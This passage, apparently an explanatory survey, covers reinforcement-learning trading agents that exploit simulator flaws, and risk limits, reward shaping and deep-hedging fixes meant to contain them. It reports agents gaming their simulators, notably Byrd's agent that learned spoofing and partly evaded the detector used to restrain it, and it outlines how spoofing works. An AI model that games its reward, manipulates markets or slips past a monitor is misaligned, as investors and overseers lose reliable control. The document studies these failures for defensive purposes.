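# Reinforcement-learning trading agents that exploit simulator flaws, and the action constraints and reward designs meant to keep them within risk limits

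## How does a trading agent learn in a simulator, and which risk limits must it obey?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the three main uses of reinforcement learning in finance: dividing money among assets, quoting prices to other traders, and carrying out large orders cheaply. Trial and error with real money is slow and expensive, so these agents usually learn in a simulator, an artificial market that supplies prices and awards hypothetical profits.

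An agent trained in a simulator may break a risk limit, such as a maximum position. It may also obey every limit and still lose money, because the profits it learned to earn existed only in the simulator.

### One training step

An agent modeled on the design in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2019) might trade a single futures contract (a standard agreement to buy or sell something at a later date) once a day. In that design, the agent observes the last 60 values of the price, of returns over periods from a month to a year, and of two common technical indicators. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps those numbers to an action, which is a target position between −1 (the largest short position, which gains when the price falls) and +1 (the largest long position).

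Suppose the agent holds nothing, the price stands at 1,000 dollars and the policy picks 0.5. Trading costs one basis point, a hundredth of one per cent, of the value traded, so the purchase costs 5 cents. The simulator now produces the next price, say 1,003. The position has gained 1.50 dollars, and the reward is that profit less the cost, 1.45 dollars. With $a$ for the position, $p$ for the price and $c$ for the cost rate, the rule is

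$$r_t = a_{t-1}\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) - c\,p_{t-1}\,|a_{t-1} - a_{t-2}|$$

Only a change of position costs anything. Holding is free, and a flip from +1 to −1 costs twice as much as entering at +1 did. (Zhang and colleagues also scale each position by the market's volatility, which this version leaves out.)

The usual formalism for this loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple

$$M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma)$$

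Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return over an episode of $n$ steps:

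$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right]$$

*Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) explains that the agent does not know $P$ and learns only from sampled transitions. During training, the simulator draws those samples, so anything the agent learns about markets reflects the simulator's $P$.

To improve the policy, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$. The policy gradient gives that direction:

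$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)$, measures how much better an action does than the policy's average action in the same state. If a second network, the critic, estimated that average at 0.40 dollars in the example, the advantage of choosing a position of 0.5 would be about 1.05 dollars, ignoring later days. The update would then make positions near 0.5 more likely in similar states.

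One lucky day can change the policy a lot, and a bad update also spoils the next batch of data, because the damaged policy collects it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) guards against this by comparing each sampled action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once the ratio of the two moves outside a narrow band around one in the direction the data supports, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The policy therefore changes in small steps. But PPO does not distinguish between profits from real market patterns and profits from simulator errors, so it will train the policy to pursue either.

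### Four kinds of simulator

Simulators differ most in what they assume about the agent's own effect on prices. In a real market, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up, an effect known as market impact. Traders reduce it by splitting large orders into many small ones. Empirical work finds that the impact of a split order grows roughly with the square root of its size, then falls to between one-half and two-thirds of its peak after the trading stops. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these findings as its standard of comparison.

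The simplest simulator replays recorded prices. To show when this is legitimate, Bai and colleagues split the state into a market part $x$ (prices, volumes, news) and a private part $z$ (the agent's cash and holdings). Replay works if $x$ evolves regardless of what the agent does, so that $P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$, and if $z$ follows from known accounting rules. This is reasonable for a small investor in heavily traded shares but fails for large or frequent orders, as *LOB-Bench* (2025) notes. For an agent whose job is to execute a large order, replay leaves out the main difficulty, which is the order's impact on prices. Bai and colleagues found that many papers on order execution still train or test on historical data and overlook this impact.

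Even if trades leave prices untouched, trading costs make the agent's problem sequential, because today's position affects the cost of tomorrow's decision. This problem is much easier than one in which trades move prices. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021) therefore goes too far in claiming that, without price impact, the agent's actions have no effect on its environment and reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

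A parametric simulator replaces the historical record with equations fitted to data. Colombi and colleagues train their agent on the Heston model, in which an asset's price and the variance of its returns both follow random processes. Unlike the historical record, such a model can generate any number of episodes. But its equations don't include the agent's trades, so the agent pays a fee without moving the price. Models of the limit order book, the running list of standing offers to buy and sell, represent the effect of trades somewhat better. In the queue-reactive model, orders arrive at rates that depend on the queues already waiting, so a large purchase that uses up a queue does move the price. However, in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) point out that after the order is complete, the simulated book "evolves as if nothing happened".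 They add a feedback term, driven by recent trades, that makes the price partly revert.

Generative networks learn from data how the market responds to an agent's orders. In *Towards Realistic Market Simulations* (2021), a network trained on past order flow simulates the rest of the market by issuing new orders in reaction to the agent's. Such reactions can be unrealistic. Nigmatulin and colleagues injected large split orders into five neural generators on five Nasdaq stocks and measured a price response in all 25 combinations. For AMD stock, the response was four to seventeen times as strong as in real markets. None of the 25 combinations showed credible evidence that the price impact faded afterwards.

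The fourth kind, the agent-based market, fills an artificial exchange with simulated traders who follow set rules. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) compared it with replay by placing a single large order in each. Under replay, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. In the agent-based market, with 100 simple traders, the price settled at a new level because the order had changed what those traders held and which offers remained. Balch and colleagues think the second result is closer to existing theories of impact, but they do not say which simulator is more realistic, since nobody can run the real market both with and without the order. Agent-based markets are also hard to fit because exchange records are anonymous, which leaves little data on how any one trader behaves. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*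 (2023) judged them not yet viable for realistic strategy evaluation.

### Measuring risk

Four measures recur in the literature, and one example can illustrate them all. An account starts at 100, has monthly profits and losses of +2, +1, −1, +2, −4, +1, −2, +3, +1 and +2, and ends at 105.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above what cash would have earned, divided by the standard deviation of returns. If cash earns nothing, the average is 0.5 a month and the standard deviation is about 2.06, so the monthly ratio is 0.24. Multiplying by the square root of twelve gives the usual annual figure, 0.84.

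Drawdown is the fall from the account's previous peak. The account reached 104 in the fourth month and fell to 99 in the seventh, so its maximum drawdown was 5/104, or 4.8 per cent.

Value at risk is the smallest loss within a stated worst fraction of outcomes. The worst fifth here consists of two months, with losses of 4 and 2, so the 80 per cent value at risk is 2. Conditional value at risk (CVaR, or expected shortfall) is the average loss within that fraction, which is 3. If the worst month had lost 14 instead of 4, the value at risk would still be 2, but CVaR would be 8 because it takes into account the size of every loss in the worst fraction.

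If the three losing months come first, the Sharpe ratio, value at risk and CVaR do not change, but the account falls from 100 to 93 and the maximum drawdown becomes 7 per cent. Zhu and Cai (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* that drawdown depends on the path of returns. They also criticise value at risk and CVaR because both depend on estimating the tail, where data are sparsest. Firms commonly set these measures at 95 or 99 per cent, and ten months of results are too few to contain a worst one per cent to average.

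### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

An action limit is a rule that code can check before an order is sent. If a firm caps a position at 100 contracts and an agent holding 80 proposes to buy 30 more, the code can reduce or refuse the order because the total would be 110. Caps on leverage and sector weights are also action limits, as are most of the controls that Zhu and Cai recommend for software with authority to trade, such as lists of approved instruments and caps on the value of an order. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction between explicit constraints, which have a formula that a computer can evaluate, and implicit ones, which need a learned check.

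Suppose the firm also caps drawdown at 5 per cent. In the example, the account stands at 100 after the fifth month and its peak is 104, so it must stay above 98.8. Checking the next order cannot establish that it will, because that depends on a future price. A drawdown cap is therefore an outcome limit, as is any limit on volatility or CVaR.

A firm can translate an outcome limit into an action limit only by assuming something about the market. If the account can lose another 1.2 before reaching its drawdown limit, and the firm assumes the asset never falls more than 10 per cent in a month, a position worth 12 is safe. If the asset then falls 20 per cent, the position loses 2.4 and the account drops to 97.6, which breaches the drawdown limit even though the agent obeyed its position limit.

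A hard constraint is a limit that the policy cannot break because of how it is built. For example, a network whose last stage can output only numbers between −1 and 1 cannot output a position of 1.3. The guarantee covers only the limit as written, so a cap of 100 contracts does not stop the money at stake from doubling when the price of a contract doubles.

A soft constraint works through a penalty during training. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard version. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 whenever the agent exceeds a limit, and the policy must keep its expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ below a threshold $d$. The algorithm trains on a penalised reward,

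$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,c(s,a)$$

and raises the price $\lambda$ while the policy overspends, lowering it when there is room to spare. At any fixed $\lambda$ the agent faces a fine. If a breach costs 2 dollars of reward and promises 3, a well-trained agent will commit it. Even a policy that meets the threshold has met it on average, which, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes, leaves room for very costly states so long as they are rare. That average also comes from the simulator. A policy that keeps its expected drawdown within bounds in a market calmer than the real one has shown little about the real one.

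In practice, action limits tend to be hard and outcome limits soft, because a program can check only action limits in advance. This is awkward because investors mostly care about outcome limits.

### The gap between simulator and market

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi$ is any one measure of performance, taken in the simulator ($s$) and in reality ($r$). A policy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in training and 0.4 in the market has a gap of 1.1. Da and colleagues trace such gaps to four parts of the decision process, and each has a plain counterpart in trading.

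The first is observation. A Heston simulator can give the agent the current variance, which nobody observes in the market. An agent that learned to rely on it would lack that input as soon as it traded live. Colombi and colleagues avoid this by giving their agent only prices, holdings and times to expiry.

A simulator may fill an order instantly at the displayed price, while a real order takes time to arrive and competes with other orders. Noble and colleagues cite evidence that races between near-simultaneous orders occur about once a minute in each stock and make up roughly 20 per cent of volume on major exchanges. An agent trained in a simulator where it always wins these races will lose many of them in a real market.

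A transition gap means that the next state follows different probabilities in the simulator than in the real market. Market impact is an obvious example. Replayed prices do not change when the agent makes a large purchase, so a policy trained on them does not account for the purchase's effect on later prices.

Finally, the reward may omit costs that traders pay in the real market. Perpetual futures, which are crypto contracts without an expiry date, require holders on one side to pay a periodic funding fee to holders on the other. A simulator without that fee overstates the profit of whichever side pays it. Simulators more often omit slippage, the difference between the price a trader expected and the price obtained. Most of the papers that Bai and colleagues examined either set slippage to zero or did not discuss it.

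The four overlap, since a late fill is an error in the action that also affects the reward. A gap can also arise in two ways. The policy may do somewhat worse in a market it has not seen, or training may have led it to rely on the simulator's mistakes because they were profitable, which is called simulator exploitation. With exploitation, more training can widen the gap, and a higher simulated profit may be a bad sign.

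## Which simulator flaws can a trading agent exploit?

### Why optimisation finds errors

The sim-to-real gap acts as an error $e(\pi)$ that the simulator adds to the true value of a policy $\pi$:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest $J_{\text{sim}}$. Let $\hat\pi$ be that policy and $\pi^*$ the one that would do best in the real market. Then $J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)$, which rearranges to

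$$e(\hat\pi) - e(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; 0$$

So the simulator overrates the selected policy at least as much as it overrates the best one. Only errors that differ between policies do harm, because an error of the same size for every policy would leave the ranking unchanged.

Luck alone can produce such errors. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 worthless strategies on one year of daily prices. Each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the measured annual ratio scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.2, so the winner will typically show a Sharpe ratio above 3, all of it error. With ten years of prices the scatter shrinks and the winner shows about 1. *VST* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the expected maximum of $N$ draws,

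$$(1-g)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + g\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2.718\,N}\right)$$

where $g \approx 0.577$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

This selection of lucky results is called backtest overfitting. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for it by comparing a result with the best that luck would produce, instead of with zero. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), with 545 trials and 139 test days, that benchmark was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized.

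The correction requires a count of trials, which is hard to define for a reinforcement-learning run because every update produces a new policy that closely resembles the last. Training can also increase the error $e$ without relying on chance. It follows the gradient of $J_{\text{sim}}$, which is the gradient of $J_{\text{real}}$ plus the gradient of $e$, so it moves the policy towards larger errors wherever they raise the score. More data reduces the part of $e$ that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from a wrong rule in the simulator.

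Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes trading agents that probably learned chance patterns in their simulator's data. Interns at the trading firm built the simulator from historical data and trained agents to reach a target position during the day, using forecasts of short-term returns to time their trades. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, learned spiky policies, in which a small change in the inputs could cause a large change in the trade. The interns found no market reason for the spikes and concluded that the policy had most likely fitted noise in the training data. Starting episodes from random states made the agent explore more but did not fix the problem. PPO, which learns from large batches of fresh experience, produced smoother policies and higher profits.

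The interns inferred the overfitting from the shape of the policy, which is reasonable but does not prove it. The SAC agent still earned more than their hand-written rule across a range of forecast accuracies, so any noise it had fitted did not make it useless. PPO's better results do not show that noise was the cause, because PPO differs from SAC in several ways.

### No market impact

A simulator that ignores market impact rewards large and frequent trades. Suppose a trade has an edge of 5 basis points, meaning that the price moves 5 basis points in its favour on average. The simulator charges a cost of 1. In the real market, the agent's own trading costs a further $12q$, where $q$ is the fraction of the position limit it uses. In basis points of the full position, the two profits are

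$$J_{\text{sim}}(q) = q(5-1) = 4q, \qquad J_{\text{real}}(q) = q(5-1-12q) = 4q - 12q^2$$

The error, $12q^2$, grows with the square of the position $q$. An agent trained in this simulator takes the largest position allowed, $q = 1$, which makes a simulated profit of 4 but a true loss of 8. The best real choice is $q = 1/6$, which earns 0.33, and any position above one-third loses money.

The agent stays within its limit throughout. Halving the limit would cut the loss from 8 to 1, but the agent would still trade three times the best amount. Cutting the limit to one-sixth of its current size would make the agent trade the best amount, but setting it there requires the impact estimate that the simulator lacks.

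Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, trained agents on Nasdaq-100 shares under two cost models. One charged a flat 10 basis points, while the other charged more when an order made up a larger share of the day's volume. Of the five algorithms they tried, TD3 with its default settings showed the clearest change. Under the flat charge, it turned over 19 per cent of its portfolio a day at an average daily cost of 200,000 dollars. Under the size-dependent charge, turnover fell to 1 per cent and the cost to 8,000 dollars, while total return on later data fell only from 22 to 18 per cent. With tuned settings, switching from the flat to the size-dependent charge lowered PPO's return from 34 to 25 per cent and raised TD3's from 24 to 30 per cent.

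The turnover figures are good evidence that training with flat costs can lead an agent to overtrade. But Abbade and Costa tested each agent under the cost model it had trained on, so they did not measure how much the flat-cost agent would have lost if its trades had moved prices.

Adding price impact to a simulator can also introduce a flaw. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a simulated market where a trade of size $v$ permanently moves the price by an amount proportional to $|v|^{0.1}$. A trade 20 times as large therefore moves the price only 1.35 times as far. An agent can buy in 20 small, equal steps, pushing the price up each time, and then sell everything in one order that pushes it down much less than the purchases pushed it up. Separate trading costs limit the profit but don't eliminate it.

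After 500 training episodes, Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent did this. In 1,000 test runs, it made a statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of volatility. At the highest level, which the researchers based on Microsoft shares, the profit was too small to distinguish from noise.

However, the agent's reward encouraged it to buy first by crediting it with the price of whatever it bought, and a rule that it must finish with no position forced the final sale. With the sign of that credit reversed, it sold first instead. The experiment therefore shows that manipulation is profitable in this simulator, but it is weaker evidence that the agent discovered the scheme by pursuing profit. If real prices respond to trades in this way, the agent has learned to manipulate the market; otherwise, the profit is an artefact.

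### Guaranteed fills at the quoted price

A market maker posts one price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, hoping to earn the difference. These offers, called limit orders, tend to execute at bad moments. When the price falls, for example, the buy order executes and leaves the market maker with an asset that has just lost value. DeLise (2024), in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, found that prices move against limit orders on average once they execute. A simulator that fills orders at random, regardless of price movements, leaves out this loss and so rewards an agent for quoting on both sides almost all the time.

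Lalor and Swishchuk (2024), in *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection*, measured how often fills are adverse, meaning the next price change goes against the new position. They ran a simple quoting rule for a day on a professional trading platform's simulator, which estimates each order's place in the queue. In crude oil futures, 518 of 625 fills were adverse. Across four heavily traded futures contracts, the share ranged from 66 to 89 per cent.

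A more sophisticated market-making strategy then traded on recorded prices under two sets of rules for filling orders. The benchmark filled an order whenever a simulated counterparty arrived and ignored whether the price had moved through it. The repaired version filled every order that the price moved through and gave the others a 20 per cent chance of being filled when a counterparty arrived. Over 330 two-minute runs in crude oil, the strategy did reasonably well under the benchmark rules and much worse under the repaired ones.

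This is close to a test of one policy in two simulators, but Lalor and Swishchuk also recalculated the strategy to account for the lower chance of a fill. The repair is also flawed in Treasury note futures, where it produced mostly favourable fills, although 89 per cent of the fills on the trading platform had been adverse.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Market-Making* (2024), by the same authors, compares SAC agents trained with and without adverse fills. Rewards during training were mostly positive without adverse fills and still largely negative with them. They trained a separate agent for each version, so again the comparison does not show how an agent trained on easy fills would perform with realistic ones.

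### Prices not yet known

Some simulators give the agent information that a live trader would not yet have, and so reward it for trading on that information. Zhu and Cai's list of "simulator shortcuts" includes trading at a price that was not available in real time and scaling rewards with statistics from future data.

Such leaks can be hard to spot. *AQuA* (2026), which concerns AI agents that research trading strategies, reports a feature that divided the day's trading volume so far by a daily figure that included later hours. At noon, the feature therefore carried information about how busy the afternoon would be. Its description sounded harmless, and an AI reviewer approved it. The developers later restricted their agents to a fixed set of operations instead of relying on review.

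Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, changed one timing rule at a time to measure how much different leaks of future information raise a model's apparent performance. In one test on large American shares, a simple regression model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68 when it used only past data and traded at the next day's opening price. Letting it see a full day's data and then trade at that day's opening price added 21.65 to the ratio. Computing its inputs from averages that extended into the future added 19.43. Three other leaks, including scaling the inputs with statistics from the full sample, added almost nothing in most settings.

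The results also show that fitting a model can magnify an error, though it does not always do so. A fixed rule that buys recent winners gained 5.41 from same-day opening trades, a quarter of what the regression gained, but two fitted neural networks gained only 4.26 and 6.09. None of the models used reinforcement learning.

In *QuantCortex*, Chan and Lee (2026) took fixed portfolio decisions and credited each new holding with a return from before the strategy could have bought it. This timing error could raise or lower measured performance, and it could reverse the ranking of strategies. An agent trained with the same error would have an incentive to seek out the trades that benefit from it.

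### Missing costs and missing failures

A simulator that leaves out the bid-ask spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices, rewards rapid trading. If the average trade gains 1 basis point before costs and crossing the spread costs 2, the agent profits in the simulator but would lose an average of 1 basis point per trade in a real market.

A simulator that omits financing costs rewards an agent for holding borrowed positions too long. Interest of 4 per cent a year comes to about 1.1 basis points a day, enough to wipe out the profit on a position that gains 1 basis point a day. Abbade and Costa's margin-trading simulator leaves out the fee for borrowing shares, which makes short sales look cheaper than they are. Saidd (2026) warns in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* that omitted costs can produce currency-trading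 policies that profit "only because the simulator is permissive".

If a simulator's data contain only surviving companies, an agent can profit in it by buying whatever has fallen furthest. Suppose the shares of 100 companies each fall from $100 to $50. Forty then recover to $100 and the other 60 become worthless. Buying one share of each company at $50 loses 20 per cent, because their average final value is $40. If the simulator contains only the 40 survivors, the same policy doubles the agent's money.

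Abbade and Costa used a list of Nasdaq-100 companies from about 2021 for data that begin in 2010, so their agents trained on companies that had done well enough to be in the index a decade later. They call the resulting bias mild. They add that a current list would be worse for their later test period, because it would exclude companies that had since left the index.

### Counterparties that react mechanically

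When simulated traders follow fixed rules, an agent can find an action that triggers a useful response and repeat it indefinitely. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) showed how this can lead an agent to trade unlawfully. American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. A typical spoofer buys shares, then posts large bids just below the market price to fake demand. Other traders raise their bids in response, and the spoofer sells its shares to them and cancels its own bids.

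Byrd's market contained 1,000 traders who mostly ignored the order book and ten fast traders who tried to predict prices from it. He added a hand-written spoofing program and recorded its actions. He then used the recordings to train a detector, a neural network that scores how much a trader's last 20 order actions look like spoofing. The score, $\Theta$, is between 0 and 1.

Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a reinforcement-learning agent that had not been told to spoof or shown how. Its reward was realised profit less a small charge for each message to the exchange. When he allowed it only to buy at once, sell or do nothing, it earned about 405 dollars a day and the detector's score was almost zero. He then let it post and cancel waiting bids as well. It earned between 24,000 and 121,000 dollars a day, depending on the size of its bids, mainly at the expense of the fast traders.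 The detector's average score was 0.755.

Byrd tried two ways of preventing this during training. The first, a form of reward shaping, reduced the reward for a profitable sale according to the detector's score:

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

With a score of 0.9, a profit of 100 dollars counted as 10. The second method, action reranking, changed the agent's choices directly. Before each move, it added each possible action to the recent history, scored the result, and multiplied that action's estimated value by $1-\Theta$, which made suspicious actions less likely.

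| Agent | Average daily profit (dollars) | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Could not post or cancel bids | 405 | 0.000 |
| All actions, no guidance | 61,764 | 0.755 |
| Reward shaping | 19,987 | 0.072 |
| Action reranking | 21,871 | 0.043 |

Both methods also eliminated rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when the agent's deceptive bids executed by accident.

The profits depended on counterparties who kept falling for spoofing. Real traders who lost this much would probably change their rules. But real markets have some of the same weakness. Spoofing has been profitable there, and American regulators filed and resolved 16 cases in 2020 alone. Byrd suggests that accidental spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation, because the law refers to intent, but he argues that firms should prevent it anyway.

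An agent can also exploit errors in the detector used in Byrd's remedy. The guided agents earned about 50 times as much as the restricted one, and the fast traders still lost heavily to them. Some of that profit may have come from legitimate use of waiting bids, and some from manipulation that the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises. The reranking formula also makes a suspicious action more likely when its estimated value is negative. For example, a detector score of 0.9 raises a value of −2 to −0.2.

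### One policy in two simulators

The most direct test of exploitation is to freeze a policy, repair the suspected flaw and run the policy again. If the profit disappears, the profit depended on the flaw. *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator* (2026) distinguishes this test from one that finds a new policy for the changed market. If the new policy also fails, the changed market may offer less profit.

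Tsaknaki and colleagues ran a frozen-policy test of this kind with a conventional optimiser rather than a reinforcement-learning agent. They estimated the impact model's parameters from 500 simulated orders, found the most profitable plan under those estimates and ran it in the market with the true parameters. Doing nothing earns zero, so the chosen plan should never show an expected loss in the estimated market. In the true market, at the middle level of volatility, the plans lost 0.256 on average, while a plan based on the true parameters gained 0.0025 on average. When the estimates came from 5,000 orders, the average loss disappeared. With 500 orders, the optimiser had plainly selected plans that looked profitable because of errors in the estimates.

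*RL-Exec* (2025) provides a counterexample with an agent trained to sell Bitcoin. The paper repeats its evaluation with market impact that fades twice or half as fast, and with a stronger or weaker temporary effect on prices. The agent kept its advantage over simpler selling methods, so the advantage is unlikely to come from one particular choice of these numbers. However, the test would not reveal an error in the form of the impact model itself.

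Poor performance on later data is much weaker evidence that an agent exploited a simulator flaw. Zhang and Yu found in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* that an agent trained on recorded prices did no better than buying and holding, which they attribute to the lack of market impact in its training. But a change in the market or a failure to learn anything useful could produce the same result. Their tests also used historical prices, so the results could not show what the agent's own trades would have cost.

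## How does a hedging agent come to speculate on its simulator's errors?

Simulator exploitation is clearest in agents that hedge options, because under some assumptions the policy they learn splits exactly into a hedge and a bet on the simulator's average price movements.

### Hedging an option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on a later date. A put option gives the right to sell. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars and can only rise to 110 or fall to 90. A bank sells a call on the share with a strike of 100 dollars and buys half a share. If the price rises, the bank owes 10 dollars on the option and gains 5 on its half share. If the price falls, it owes nothing and loses 5 on its half share. The bank loses 5 dollars either way, so it breaks even if it charged 5 dollars for the option.

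Real prices can take many values, so the bank has to keep adjusting its holding. In delta hedging, it holds a number of shares equal to the option's delta, the change in the option's value when the share price rises by a dollar. Delta hedging reproduces the option's payoff exactly only in an idealised market where trading is continuous and has no transaction costs.

Deep hedging, which Hans Buehler and three colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the formula with a neural network. The network chooses the holding at each step of a simulated price path, using inputs such as the price, the volatility and the time left. If $G(a)$ is the trading gain from strategy $a$ and $Z$ is what the bank owes at the end, the final result is $G(a) - Z$. Training adjusts the network to improve a score computed from the results on many paths. One common score is the average of the exponential utility

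$$u(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda x}}{\lambda}$$

which penalises a loss more than it rewards an equal gain. A larger $\lambda$ means more aversion to risk. This score treats a dollar earned by betting on the share the same as a dollar saved by hedging.

### What a rising decade does to the simulator

*Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Murray and colleagues, 2021) described the problem after a ten-year period in which the S&P 500 index of large American companies had risen. A simulator fitted to such a decade produces prices with a positive drift, so they rise on average. An agent trained on those prices learns that owning the market is profitable. It also learns to sell puts, because the seller collects money at the start and pays out only if the market falls.

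Some of this profit is real, because put sellers earn a premium on average for bearing the risk of a crash, as Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) note in an earlier paper also titled *Deep Hedging*. They object that a policy trained on the fitted drift relies too heavily on the drift's size and persistence.

If the index has a volatility of 20 per cent a year, the average of ten annual returns has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so a measured drift of 10 per cent is compatible with a true drift anywhere between about −2 and 22 per cent. Ten years of daily returns measure volatility much more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.3 points if the returns are independent and roughly normal. The drift is therefore among the least reliable parts of a fitted simulator, and an agent can bet on it by buying more of the index.

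### Separating the hedge from the bet

If the simulator in the first example gives the share a 60 per cent chance of rising, half a share still removes all the risk, but an agent with exponential utility and $\lambda = 0.05$ will learn to hold 0.905 shares. This is the sum of the true hedge of 0.5 and a bet of 0.405 on the rise, which the same agent would make even if it had no option position.

With 0.905 shares, the bank gains 4.05 dollars after a rise and loses 4.05 after a fall, and it expects to gain 0.81. If the true chance of a rise is 50 per cent, it takes this risk for an average gain of zero. If the chance is 40 per cent, it loses an average of 0.81 on a position it regards as a hedge. A position cap would only reduce the speculation. With a cap of 0.7 shares, the agent would hold 0.7, which is within the limit but still includes 0.2 shares of speculation.

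Buehler and colleagues state the general result for exponential utility and no trading costs:

$$a_P^* = a_Q^* + a_0^*$$

The hedge that the agent learns under the simulator's own probabilities $P$, written $a_P^*$, has two parts. The first, $a_0^*$, is the best strategy for an agent that starts with an empty portfolio. It is a statistical arbitrage, meaning that its expected profit is positive. The second, $a_Q^*$, is the best hedge under adjusted probabilities $Q$ that remove the drift. Because the bet $a_0^*$ does not depend on the option, a bank that sold a different option would make the same bet on top of a different hedge.

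The proof is short. Without costs, trading gains add up, so $G(a) = G(a - a_0^*) + G(a_0^*)$. Maximising exponential utility means minimising the average of $e^{-\lambda(G(a)-Z)}$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{-\lambda(G(a)-Z)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{-\lambda G(a_0^*)}\,e^{-\lambda(G(a-a_0^*)-Z)}\right] = C\;\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{-\lambda(G(a-a_0^*)-Z)}\right]$$

where $Q$ weights each path in proportion to $e^{-\lambda G(a_0^*)}$ and $C$ is a constant. Finding the best $a$ under $P$ is therefore the same problem as finding the best $a - a_0^*$ under $Q$. With costs the split is no longer exact, because a purchase for the hedge can cancel a sale for the bet and save the cost of both.

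Horikawa and Nakagawa (2025), in *ディープヘッジとデルタヘッジの関連性と統計的裁定戦略の活用*, a Japanese presentation on how deep hedging relates to delta hedging, prove a similar result for a wider class of risk measures. If delta hedging reproduces the option perfectly and a unique best speculative strategy exists, the deep hedge equals the delta hedge plus that strategy. They tested this with exponential scoring by raising the simulated drift from zero to 20 per cent a year while keeping volatility at 20 per cent. The gap between the deep hedge and the delta hedge grew with the drift, but stayed near zero when they subtracted the separately computed speculative strategy.

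### Removing the drift

Buehler and colleagues' remedy changes how much each simulated path counts and leaves the paths themselves alone. It has four steps:

1. Generate a large set of paths from the fitted simulator.
2. Train an agent with an empty portfolio on them, to find the best speculative strategy $a_0^*$.
3. Weight each path by the marginal utility of that strategy's result, which is the value of one extra dollar on that path. For exponential utility, this is proportional to $e^{-\lambda G(a_0^*)}$.
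4. Train the hedging agent on the weighted paths.

An extra dollar is worth less to an agent that has already won its bet, so step 3 lowers the weight of paths where speculation succeeded and raises the weight of paths where it failed. In the example, the weight on a rise falls from 60 to 50 per cent, which removes the share's drift, and the retrained agent holds half a share.

The weights remove the drift exactly because $a_0^*$ is optimal. At the optimum, buying slightly more of any asset cannot raise expected utility, and neither can buying slightly less. If $\Delta H$ is the asset's price change, this means

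$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[u'(G(a_0^*))\,\Delta H\right] = 0$$

which also says that the weighted average price change is zero. A price whose expected future value equals its current value is a martingale, and many different sets of weights could turn the simulated prices into martingales. With exponential utility, these weights change the original probabilities least, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another.

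With trading costs, some drift can remain. If buying a share costs 1 dollar and its price rises by 0.80 on average, no agent can profit from the rise. Buehler and colleagues therefore require only that the expected final price lie between what a seller would receive and what a buyer would pay:

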